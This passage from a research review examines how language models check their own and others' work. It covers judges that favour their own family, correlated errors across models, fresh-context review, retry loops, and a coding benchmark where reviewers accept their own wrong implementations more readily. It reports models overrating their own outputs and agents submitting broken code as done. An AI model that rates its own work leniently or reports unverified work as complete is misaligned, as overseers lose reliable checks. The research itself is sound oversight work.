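Lu and colleagues tested 37 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of problems, including school mathematics, Sudoku, logic puzzles and factual questions. Their main comparison used 21 post-trained models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. Each verifier saw a problem and an answer that the prompt described as a student's, reasoned about it, and judged it correct or incorrect. Models that checked their own answers therefore did so in a fresh context, without being told the answers were their own.

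Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers, slightly larger when they checked answers from other models in their family, and largest when they checked answers from other families. The results are plotted as trends, without an average gain for each arrangement, so it is hard to say how large the advantage of an outside verifier was. The advantage came from differences in false acceptance rates. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families.

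Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from checking their own work. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A second check by the same model may well miss the same errors as the first.

The researchers measured how similar two models were by converting their solutions to the same problems into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and comparing them. Across 108 pairings of models from different families, verifiers accepted more wrong answers from generators that resembled them, and the gain from verification was smaller. False acceptance also rose with similarity in 24 pairings within families, but the gains were too small to show a clear trend. A verifier might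 accept similar solutions because their style is familiar or because it makes the same mistakes, and the correlation doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Part of the advantage of outside verifiers comes from how gain depends on the generator's accuracy. If a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, accuracy among the accepted answers is 3 points higher than the generator's when the generator is right 90% of the time, but 10 points higher when it is right 40% of the time. A strong model can therefore improve accuracy less by checking its own answers than by checking those of weaker models. The false acceptance rate doesn't depend directly on the generator's accuracy, although a strong model's wrong answers tend to come from harder questions.

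Some of the families are also closely related. The DeepSeek models in this study are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further, and the wider comparison of all 37 models counts a base model and its post-trained version as different families. Comparing models from unrelated developers might show a larger advantage.

Gains also depended on the type of task, and were larger in mathematics, Sudoku and logic than in factual questions. A verifier can check a completed Sudoku grid by looking for repeated digits, which is much easier than filling in the grid, whereas checking a factual answer usually requires knowledge of the fact.

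### Judges that favour their own family

A critic from the same family may also show a version of self-preference. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested judges from four open-weight families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family answered 194 everyday prompts, and a judge from each family compared every pair of answers in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in total. No judge saw its own answers, so any favouritism was towards other models in its family.

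An answer scored 1 if the judge chose it in both orders and 0.5 if the judge's choice changed with the order. The simplest measure of bias is how much more support a judge gives its own family's answers than other families' answers, but this mixes favouritism with quality. The Qwen judge gave its family's answers 16.0 points more support, and the Yi judge gave its family's answers 0.4 points less. Qwen's answers were also the best of the four, and Yi's were the worst.

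Awuni and colleagues therefore compared different judges' support for the same answers:

family preference = support from the same family's judge − average support from the other judges

Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other judges. Yi's received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Both judges therefore favored their own family's answers by 7.6 points. The gap was 3.4 points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma, and the average across the four families was 6.7.

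These figures may understate the preference, because the judges changed their choice when the order of the answers changed in 55% of pairs, and each such pair counts as a tie. The preference remained when the researchers adjusted for which answer human raters thought was better, using only the pairs on which two raters agreed.

Judges seem to prefer answers from their own model family partly because the style is familiar. On average, a judge assigned about twice the probability to tokens in its own family's answers as to tokens in other families' answers. Adjusting for this difference reduced the statistical effect of family by 61%. This suggests that replacing a judge with another model from the same family leaves much of a style-based bias in place, but it doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference, because nobody varied how predictable the answers were while keeping their quality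 fixed.

### The changing evidence for a fresh session

A fresh context is the simplest form of separation because it needs no second model. In March 2026, *Cross-Context Review* reported that using a fresh context clearly improved error detection, but its author, Tae-Eun Song, later withdrew much of that claim.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 items in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Five errors were then planted in each, for a total of 150. One made a business-day calculator count Saturday as a working day, and another credited OpenAI with a protocol Anthropic created. Claude reviewed every item three times under each of four conditions. The table gives its F1 scores, which combine the share of planted errors a review found with the share of its findings that matched a planted error.

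| Review by Claude | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, item only | 37.2 | 25.0 | 23.7 | 28.6 |
| Same session, one review | 25.7 | 28.6 | excluded | 27.1 |
| Fresh session, item and original request | 23.8 | 20.8 | 26.9 | 23.8 |
| Same session, second review | 18.7 | 22.5 | 23.9 | 21.7 |

The fresh session ranked first only in run 1, although the first version of the paper reported the same ranking in all three runs and tested only run 1 for significance. Song also found that the script used to save the results of the third same-session run already contained 92% of the finding descriptions word for word, so Song could not confirm that they were unedited model output. That run scored 19.4, well below the other two.

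Without it, a fresh session beat a single same-session review by only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.26), whereas the difference would have counted as significant with it (*p* = 0.043). The narrower finding that a review in a fresh session beat a second review in the same session did hold up, but many of the fresh reviews were in English while the same-session ones were mostly in Korean, so context was not the only difference.

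This doesn't contradict the large effect of context that Khullar and colleagues found. They compared ratings of patches that a model had just written in its own turn. Under the prompts Song specifies, the same-session reviewer received the item again in a new user turn, and the errors in it had been planted afterwards. A fresh session therefore had little of the position effect left to remove. The same-session reviewer could also see the original request, which the fresh-session reviewer could not.

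### Adding an outside reviewer

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, October 2026) reused these items and Claude's reviews and added three outside reviewers: GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each reviewed the items with and without the original request. In all, the study had ten conditions and 900 sessions.

GPT-5.4 had the highest average scores, 32.3 with the request and 32.1 without it. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 26.8 and 29.0, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0 and 27.0. Only Claude's second review in the same session differed significantly from its review in a fresh session. A single review by an outside model was therefore not clearly better than a fresh review by Claude, and the weakest outside reviewer scored lower than the fresh review.

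Pairs of reviews gave a clearer result. Two fresh Claude reviews together matched 64 of the 150 planted errors (42.7%), while a Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review together matched 85 (56.7%). The difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.7 to 22.0.

GPT-5.4 matched 64 errors by itself, as many as the two Claude reviews combined, which weakens the case for using different models. The fairer comparison is between the mixed pair and two reviews by GPT-5.4. On the 29 items with complete records, the mixed pair matched 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews matched 76, a difference of 4.1 points that was not significant. Much of the apparent benefit of using a different model could therefore come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer.

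Song's design can't separate the two explanations, reviewer skill and independence, because Claude wrote all the items and each level of outside ability had only one reviewer. Separating them would require at least two models that each write items and review both sets. If GPT-5.4 were simply the better reviewer, it would find more errors in both sets. If independence mattered, each model would have an advantage on the other's work.

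The two models found partly different errors. Of the 85 that the mixed pair matched, both reviews found 35, Claude alone found 21 and GPT-5.4 alone found 29. Across all the runs, two fresh Claude reviews shared 52% of the errors that either had found, while Claude and GPT-5.4 shared 46%. But their misses were far from independent. Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, so independent reviews would together have found about 96, not 85. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share found only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

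The best reviewer also depended on the material. On code, Claude's fresh review scored 40.7, ahead of every outside reviewer. On the tutorials, every outside reviewer beat Claude, scoring between 30.1 and 42.1 to Claude's 24.5. Outside reviewers can have gaps of their own. By a rough keyword count, 136 of their 1,995 false alarms were claims that some feature or tool mentioned in Claude's work did not exist.

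### What the matching program could miss

Weaknesses in the measurements affect the 14-point result. A program checked whether a review had found a planted error by comparing the line numbers, keywords and error types in the review with those of the planted error. A matching line number alone counted as a find, so a reviewer could get credit for a different complaint about the same line. The program also counted correct reports of unplanted errors as false alarms.

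The program also compared each finding with keywords that were mostly in Korean. In run 1, which produced the 14-point difference, 20 of Claude's 30 fresh reviews were in English. The program may have missed some of their correct findings, which would have made the second Claude review seem less useful. Across runs, pairs of Claude reviews matched between 30.0% and 42.7% of the errors, and mixed pairs matched between 44.7% and 56.7%. The published comparison uses the highest figure for each.

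Song still can't check Claude's findings against the model's original output, because only transcriptions survive. The GPT-5.4 sessions ran through a coding agent that could read files in its working directory. None of the findings from these sessions mentioned the answer files, but Song has no record of which directory the agent used.

The errors were also an easy case for self-review in one respect. According to Song's logs, which include the correct version of each passage, Claude planted the errors, so it probably knew enough to recognise most of them. An outside model should help most with errors caused by gaps in the generator's knowledge, and this experiment contains few of those.

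To test the result on natural errors, Song re-analysed public data from 2024 in which GPT-4 and Llama 2 had checked their own answers. Replacing one of two self-checks with a check by Claude 3 Opus changed the detection rate for wrong answers by only 0.5 percentage points (confidence interval −1.2 to 2.2). The outside check found more of GPT-4's errors and fewer of Llama 2's. False alarms also rose for GPT-4 and fell for Llama 2, so these differences may have come from how strict each critic was.

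### Ability and independence

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) comes closer to the design Song's study lacked. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each wrote solutions to programming problems, and each reviewed its own solutions and the other model's.

Review by Claude raised the pass rate of GPT-5.5's solutions by 18.1 percentage points, while GPT-5.5's review of its own solutions raised it by 12.9. Claude was the stronger programmer, and its review of its own solutions changed almost nothing, repairing three and breaking three. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, the pass rate fell significantly below its level without review. An outside critic therefore doesn't guarantee improvement. One weaker than the generator may reject correct work it doesn't understand and replace it with something worse.

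*PROVE* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind *Cognitive Surgery*) found a similar mixture of ability and independence with medical images. Four models gave 8,048 test answers to questions about scans. To check an answer, a verifier might answer reworded versions of the question, describe the image without seeing the proposed answer, or choose between that answer and a plausible alternative. A small statistical model then turned the results into a risk score.

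The AUROC was 0.821 when GPT-5.4 checked all the answers and 0.726 when each model checked its own. The table shows why this difference reflects more than the critic's independence.

| Model | Checking its own answers | Checking all four models' answers | GPT-5.4 checking this model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.801 | 0.821 | 0.801 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.648 | 0.689 | 0.844 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.645 | 0.735 | 0.799 |
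| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.642 | 0.712 | 0.836 |

The outside verifier was always GPT-5.4, which was the best at checking every model's answers. That included its own, so an outsider would have checked them less accurately. Using GPT-5.4 instead of Claude to check Claude's answers raised the AUROC by 0.196. But Claude's AUROC was only 0.041 higher on all four models' answers than on its own, so most of the improvement came from using a better verifier.

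Each model scored 0.02 to 0.09 lower on its own answers than on the full set. Zhou and colleagues conclude that every model did worst on its own answers, but GPT-5.4 scored 0.801 on its own and 0.799 on Gemini's. The differences from the full set compare each verifier with itself, so they can't come from switching to a stronger verifier, although some models' errors may be easier to spot. Together with Jin and colleagues' own-error odds ratios, these differences suggest that independence matters, but in Zhou and colleagues' study it mattered less than ability.

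### Errors that different models share

An outside critic can't catch an error that it would make itself. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

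Shared errors limit the gain from a separate critic. Suppose a generator and a critic each answer 70 of 100 four-option questions correctly, with both right on 55 and both wrong on 15. The critic solves each question itself and accepts the generator's answer if it matches its own. It accepts the 55 correct answers and, if the models give the same wrong answer on 60% of their shared failures, 9 wrong ones. The accepted answers are then 85.9% correct, a gain of 15.9 points. If the models gave the same wrong answer only at the chance rate of one in three, the critic would accept 5 wrong answers and the gain would be 21.7 points.

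Models from the same company shared more errors, but accuracy had a larger effect. On the first leaderboard, Kim and colleagues' regression predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the prediction rises to about 74%. Coming from the same company adds only 2 percentage points. A developer who replaces a weak outside critic with a strong one may therefore get a better critic whose errors are also more like the generator's.

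Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer keys. If a key is wrong, two accurate models will both choose the right answer and are both marked wrong. As a model makes fewer real errors, these cases make up a larger share of its apparent errors.

Kim and colleagues also used the best model from each company as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers when they had given the same ones. They underrated more accurate models because they rejected correct answers that they had missed. This may be one reason GPT-5.5's reviews made Claude's code worse.

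Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 80% of questions, even if their mistakes have nothing in common. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, a measure of similarity that removes the agreement accuracy alone would produce. By this measure, too, errors became more alike as models became more capable. Judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for how capable those models were.

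### Forecasts and legal questions

Two 2026 studies looked for shared errors outside standard benchmarks, but some of their figures are less striking than they seem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro give probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome coded as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concluded that the three behave like a single forecaster with some noise.

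However, every model's error on a question is measured against the same outcome, which by itself makes the errors correlated. If two forecasters independently chose probabilities at random between 0 and 1, and half the questions resolved as "yes", their errors would have a correlation of 0.75. The 0.77 is therefore weak evidence that the models share a way of reasoning. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a better sign of a shared bias.

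Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%.

The majority vote was more accurate than the average model, which was right about 75% of the time. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority would have been right on about 98% of the questions. The vote fell short of that because the models often failed on the same questions. Some of this overlap came from problems with the questions rather than shared misconceptions about the law. Two of the ten hardest questions were about a resolution that the models had not been given, and another had a self-contradictory answer option.

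At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% figure is therefore weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' view that the models collectively know the answers. It is also a poor guide to how much a better way of combining their answers could achieve.

### The limit on adding more critics

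If one outside critic shares some of the generator's errors, a developer might add several more. The benefit depends on how strongly the critics' errors correlate. For *k* judges with an average correlation of *r* between their errors,

effective number of judges = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 in a panel of nine judges, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)). All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

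*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found weaker error correlations in a panel of ten open-weight judges, which together provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Two Qwen judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39. The average between different models was 0.24, so using a different model removed about a third of the correlation.

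The formula also limits the effective number of judges to 1/*r*, however many are added. At a correlation of 0.391, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

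## What biased self-critique does to an agent's retries

Whoever the critic is, its verdict often decides what an agent does next, with no person looking. The usual arrangement is a retry loop:

1. The agent writes an attempt, such as the function `total`.
2. A critic, often the same model, examines the attempt.
3. If the critic accepts it, the loop stops and the agent submits the attempt.
4. If the critic rejects it, the agent revises the attempt in light of the critique and returns to step 2, up to a fixed number of rounds.

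A false acceptance ends the loop with the bug still in place, while a false rejection sends a correct function to step 4, where the agent may break it. Models overrate their own patches, which makes false acceptance more likely.

Suppose the agent writes 100 functions, half of them correct. The critic accepts 60% of the wrong functions and rejects 20% of the correct ones. Each revision step repairs a quarter of the rejected functions that were wrong and breaks half of those that were correct.

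| Stage | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First attempts | 50 | 50 |
| Round 1: accepted | 40 | 30 |
| Round 1: rejected | 10 | 20 |
| The rejected 30 after revision (5 repaired, 5 broken) | 10 | 20 |
| Round 2: accepted | 8 | 12 |
| Round 2: rejected | 2 | 8 |
| The rejected 10 after revision (2 repaired, 1 broken) | 3 | 7 |
| Final result | 51 | 49 |

After forty revisions, one more function is correct, and the critic now approves 42 of the 49 wrong ones. Verifier gain would miss part of this because it compares the accepted answers with all answers, while the loop's result also depends on how revision changes the rejected ones.

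Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula for one round. The harm rate is the share of correct answers that the round makes wrong, and the recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that it corrects. If *A* is the accuracy before the round,

change in accuracy = (1 − *A*) × recovery rate − *A* × harm rate

In the first round of the example, the harm rate is 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10 and the recovery rate is 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10, so the two effects cancel. If 80 of the 100 functions had been correct at the start, retries at the same rates would have broken 8 and repaired 2, so a better generator needs a more careful critic.

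Further rounds don't necessarily help. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) covers a simpler loop in which the model reconsiders every answer in every round and sees only the latest version. If the two rates stay constant, accuracy approaches

recovery rate / (recovery rate + harm rate)

With both rates at 0.10, an agent that starts at 80% accuracy falls to 74%, then 69%, and gradually approaches 50%. Real rates probably change between rounds, since the errors that survive early rounds tend to be harder. Stopping at the first acceptance protects correct answers from this decline, but it also means the agent never retries a wrong answer it has accepted.

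### Two opposite findings in 2023

The first experiments with such loops seemed to give conflicting results. Madaan and colleagues reported large gains for GPT-4 on several tasks. Its preference score for dialogue replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, and its score for writing a sentence that uses up to 30 given concepts rose from 15% to 45%. Its mathematics score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. When an outside source indicated whether the models' current answer was wrong, the gain in mathematics exceeded 5 points.

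*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, October 2023) tested models on reasoning tasks with and without an answer key. With the key, the loop stopped as soon as the answer was right. Without it, the model had to review its own answer, write feedback and answer again. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and task | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Answer key stops the loop |
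|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Using the answer key in step 3 prevents the agent from stopping on a wrong answer or retrying a right one. Without the key, GPT-3.5 was more likely to change a right answer in mathematics to a wrong one than to correct a wrong one. The common-sense questions were multiple-choice, with wrong options that looked somewhat relevant, and asking the model to look for problems may have pushed it towards another option. The GPT-4 figures come from samples of 200 questions, so a drop of 4 points is only eight answers.

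Huang and colleagues also found that, in one of the earlier successes, some of the benefit attributed to self-critique had come from better instructions. In the task with 30 concepts, the feedback prompt explained the requirement more fully than the first prompt had. When they put the full requirement in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% without any refinement. Refining those answers with the original feedback prompts lowered the score to 75.1%.

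The loop can produce both results. Feedback can help when a draft lacks something visible, such as a friendly tone or a required word. In mathematics the critic has to judge correctness, and a poor critic either leaves the answer unchanged or makes it worse. The five-round medical loop described earlier lost accuracy in the same way.

### Scores that rise when the work does not

*Self-Refine* used the last draft as its result. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied a loop that keeps a revision only if the model scores it higher than the previous version. They ran it for up to ten rounds with six models on translation, sentence writing and mathematics.

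They measured self-bias with two statistics. For each output, let *x* be the model's score minus the true score. The first statistic, bias, is the average of *x*, so a positive value means the model overrates its work. The second, distance skewness, measures whether the errors lean to one side of zero:

distance skewness = 1 − (sum of |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ|) / (sum of |*x*ᵢ + *x*ⱼ|)

Both sums run over all pairs of outputs. Distance skewness is 0 when overrating and underrating mirror each other, and 1 when the model overrates every output by the same amount. It can detect uneven errors that cancel out in the average. If a model overrates one output by 4 points and underrates four others by 1 point each, the bias is 0 but the distance skewness is 1 − 40/64, or about 0.38.

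A graduate student marked 50 Yoruba-to-English translations per model before the first refinement and 50 after the tenth. Scores ran from −25 to 0, with 0 for a perfect translation.

| Model | Bias, start | Bias, after ten rounds | Distance skewness, start | Distance skewness, after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 | 0.46 | 0.77 |

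The translations had not measurably improved, although they scored higher on an automatic measure of fluency. In one case, GPT-4 mistranslated a reference to four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic as four rats that had developed diabetes. GPT-4 and the human rater both scored this translation −11. After two refinements, the sentence still described four diabetic rats, but "At this point" had become "Presently". The human rater again gave it −11, while GPT-4 gave it 0, a perfect score.

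This growth can occur even if the model's preference for its own work stays constant. Any critic whose scores contain random error will tend to overrate the versions it keeps, because it favours versions whose scores are too high by chance. Xu and colleagues saw the same growth without refinement when a model picked the translation it rated highest from several of its own. Llama-2-7B's bias rose from 8.8 with one candidate to 20.9 with 32. The two statistics also measure overrating in general rather than self-preference, because they don't compare the model's work with other models' work.

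Larger model size and outside feedback both reduced the bias, the feedback more directly. The bias of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 stopped growing after about five rounds, while that of the 7- and 13-billion versions kept growing. For the outside feedback, a separate model compared each draft with a reference translation and gave the generator the location, type and severity of each error, but no corrections. With that help, GPT-4's translation about the mice improved from −11 to −1 in two rounds. GPT-4 could evidently correct its errors once it had reliable information about where they were. This kind of feedback has limited practical use, however, because a system that already has a reference translation has little need for a new one.

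### What training for reasoning changed

Reasoning models now do much of this checking before giving a final answer, as the results from Tsui and from Lu and colleagues suggested. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what eight reasoning models did after first reaching a candidate answer, and found that more than 90% of their later reflections confirmed that answer. In most cases, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

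When a model's first answers are mostly right, an explicit second round can improve little. Zhang measured the effect of one revision in 29 open-weight models. Phi-4-reasoning-plus first answered 1,220 of 1,319 school mathematics problems correctly. Its revision fixed 27 of the 99 wrong answers (a recovery rate of 27%) but spoiled 31 of the 1,220 right ones (a harm rate of only 2.5%), for a net loss of four correct answers. A token limit cut off about half of the model's first reasoning traces, so it might behave differently with a higher limit.

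Reasoning models can still gain from revision when their initial accuracy is lower. On the same problems, a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on reasoning traces gained 6.5 points, with a harm rate of 4.2%. Llama-3.1-8B, which is not a reasoning model, gained 25.5 points despite a harm rate of 19.1%, but its initial accuracy was 17%. It reached 65% on similar problems in Tsui's benchmark, so the prompt or the answer format probably lowered its initial accuracy here. Across all models, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 in school mathematics and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect.

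The outcome of a retry depends heavily on how easily the model can check an answer. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz et al., 2026) tested five recent models on tasks that included satisfiability problems, where the model must set variables to "true" or "false" so that a logical formula holds. As with a Sudoku grid, checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on these problems rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and it didn't change any correct answers to wrong ones. No model did so on more than 2.1% of the whole set.

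On expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which offer no such check, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose only from 34.2% to 35.4% after self-correction. The model changed 10.6% of all its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, so it lost more than a quarter of its initially correct answers. Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that self-correction lowers reasoning accuracy. That is therefore no longer a general rule, but revision without new evidence still carries the risk they described.

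### Twenty requests with nobody checking

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, November 2026) measures what happens when an agent keeps building on work that only it has approved. Its benchmark, BOBA-Bench, contains 280 chains of 20 coding requests each, taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. The agent starts each request in a fresh conversation, with the code it left after the previous one. It can run code and write tests, and it submits when it considers the request done. Hidden tests then check the submission and all earlier work, but the agent never learns the results, and the next request follows whether or not the tests pass.

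Ten agents attempted every chain eight times. On average, their code passed every hidden test at the end of 51% of chains, ranging from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. The agents completed only 39% of attempts without ever missing a request or breaking an earlier test. The same agents completed about 95% of requests taken one at a time.

The contrast between 95% and 51% is not by itself evidence that mistakes spread. If each request had an independent 95% chance of success, all 20 would succeed in only 36% of chains. Giving agents the same request on different starting code provides better evidence. After an undetected mistake, the next request failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often than it did on the human developers' code. Who had written the code made little difference, since agents did only 1 point worse on their own code than on the developers' code when all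 earlier requests had passed the hidden tests.

One failure shows how false acceptance ends the loop early. GPT-5.6 had added three markers to a command-line library, and two of them registered a command even when used alone. The next request was to make the markers work together on one function. In its new conversation, the agent saw that the previous commit had just introduced the markers, decided that it had no earlier behaviour to preserve, and removed the stand-alone use. All 41 visible application tests passed, and the agent submitted. Two hidden tests from the previous request now failed, and kept failing for the rest of the chain.

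The agents' own tests were a poor guide to when to stop. In a sample of 600 submissions from earlier runs of five models, the agent's last test run had passed before 78% of the wrong submissions and 73% of the correct ones. In at least 14% of the wrong submissions, the agent's own output had named a test that later failed in the hidden check.

### Ten reviewers, with the author hidden

Cuadron and Gupta then asked whether a reviewer could supply the missing check. They collected 109 wrong implementations from each of the ten models and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. Each model was therefore capable of solving the requests it had got wrong. All ten models reviewed all 2,180 implementations in fresh contexts, with identifying details removed from the project history. They could write and run tests before accepting or rejecting each implementation.

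They were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The last column of the table shows how much more often each model accepted its own wrong implementations than other models' wrong ones.

| Reviewer | Wrong work accepted | Correct work rejected | Extra acceptance of own wrong work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 15 points (91% against 75%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 5 points (94% against 88%) |
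| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | No clear difference |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | No clear difference |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 4 points (98% against 94%) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.5% | 1.2% | No clear difference |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | No clear difference |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 30 to 36 points |
| GPT-6.1 | 41.6% | 57.1% | 30 to 36 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 30 to 36 points |

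Each of the three GPT models judged its own code less strictly than code from any other model. Each accepted 68% to 82% of its own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of other models', and rejected 14% to 34% of its own correct implementations, compared with 45% to 61% of other models'. The GPT models were strict even with one another's code, so the gap doesn't come from GPT errors being hard for every model to find.

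The other seven reviewers accepted so much wrong work that they had little room to be more lenient with their own. Odds ratios, which Jin and colleagues used for the medical models, make the comparison fairer. Claude Opus 5.5's rates of 91% and 75% give an odds ratio of about 3.4. The midpoints of the two GPT ranges, 75% and 44.5%, give about 3.7. By this measure, the most discerning Claude model favoured its own errors nearly as strongly as the GPT models did.

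Models may show this favouritism without recognising their own work. Every wrong implementation in the test had already passed its author's checks, because the author had submitted it. As with the medical models, a reviewer that relies on its own solution could approve its own work again and reject correct work that follows a different reading of the request. In a related experiment, four models wrote tests from the request alone, and the developers' correct code passed only 30% to 56% of those test suites. The review experiment doesn't separate this explanation from a preference for familiar code.

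A developer who switches reviewers may therefore replace one kind of error with the other. Suppose Claude Opus 5.5 submits 100 implementations, 80 of them correct. If it reviews them itself, it accepts about 18 of the 20 wrong ones and rejects about 6 of the correct ones. GPT-6 Astra, at its average rates, would accept 8 wrong ones but reject 47 correct ones.

The new reviewer looks much stricter, but the agent now has to revise 59 implementations, 47 of which were already correct. In Cuadron and Gupta's repair tests, Opus 5.5 fixed about 17% of its incorrect submissions after one rejection without an explanation, and it broke 4.5% to 9.5% of correct submissions that were wrongly rejected. At those rates, the revisions would repair about 2 of the 12 wrong implementations and break 2 to 4 of the correct ones. The results might be better if the reviewer explained its objections, provided they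 were right.

### One message from outside

In those repair tests, the feedback came from hidden tests, a much better critic than the model itself. Whenever a request left a hidden test failing, the agent was told that external verification had failed, but not what was wrong, and it had one chance to repair the work before the next request. In a comparison of single attempts, average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%.

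The gain ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 to 22 points for GLM-5.3 and was statistically clear for seven of the ten agents. Agents repaired 8% to 30% of newly failing tests during the next request without a message, and 28% to 60% with one. In a version where the agent kept its conversation, requests that followed a successful repair failed no more often than requests that built on code that was correct from the start. Restarting in a fresh conversation without the message generally did not help, so the agents needed the message as well as a second look.

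Even with this critic, the share of chains in which the agent broke a working test rose by 3 to 9 points during revision, probably because the repair began in a new conversation and the agent had to work out its own code again.

When GPT-5.6 kept its conversation, it repaired 30% of its misses after one bare rejection message and 54% when the message was repeated for up to eight rounds. When the message named the failing tests, it repaired 46% in a single round. A rejected agent has to guess which of its assumptions was wrong, and knowing which test failed narrows the possibilities.

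The hidden tests never gave a wrong verdict, but no practical reviewer is that reliable, so Cuadron and Gupta added false alarms for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra on 100 chains. Rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered completion by at most 2 points, while rejecting half of them removed most of the benefit. About 98% of these needless repairs left the work passing, in part because the agents still had the conversation in which they had written it. When the repair started in a fresh conversation, a false alarm led the agent to break something in 3.5% to 11.4% of cases. A fresh context can therefore make revising work riskier, even though it is useful for judging it.

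### How the same model can verify better

*VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reported that a model can usefully check its own long tasks, although BOBA-Bench, published a month later, might suggest otherwise. *VeriHarness* tested two models, each as both generator and verifier, on five benchmarks of office and coding work, such as writing reports from many files or completing spreadsheets. The verifier had no access to reference answers or the graders' criteria. One of the two models was Claude Opus 4.8, which accepted 95% of the wrong implementations in BOBA-Bench.

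VeriHarness starts with ten attempts at the same task. Two copies of the model then investigate them in separate contexts. One looks for claims on which the attempts disagree and checks them against the source files. The other looks for evidence against claims that all ten share, and for requirements that all ten overlooked. A third copy reads both sets of findings, picks the best attempt and revises it where the evidence supports a change.

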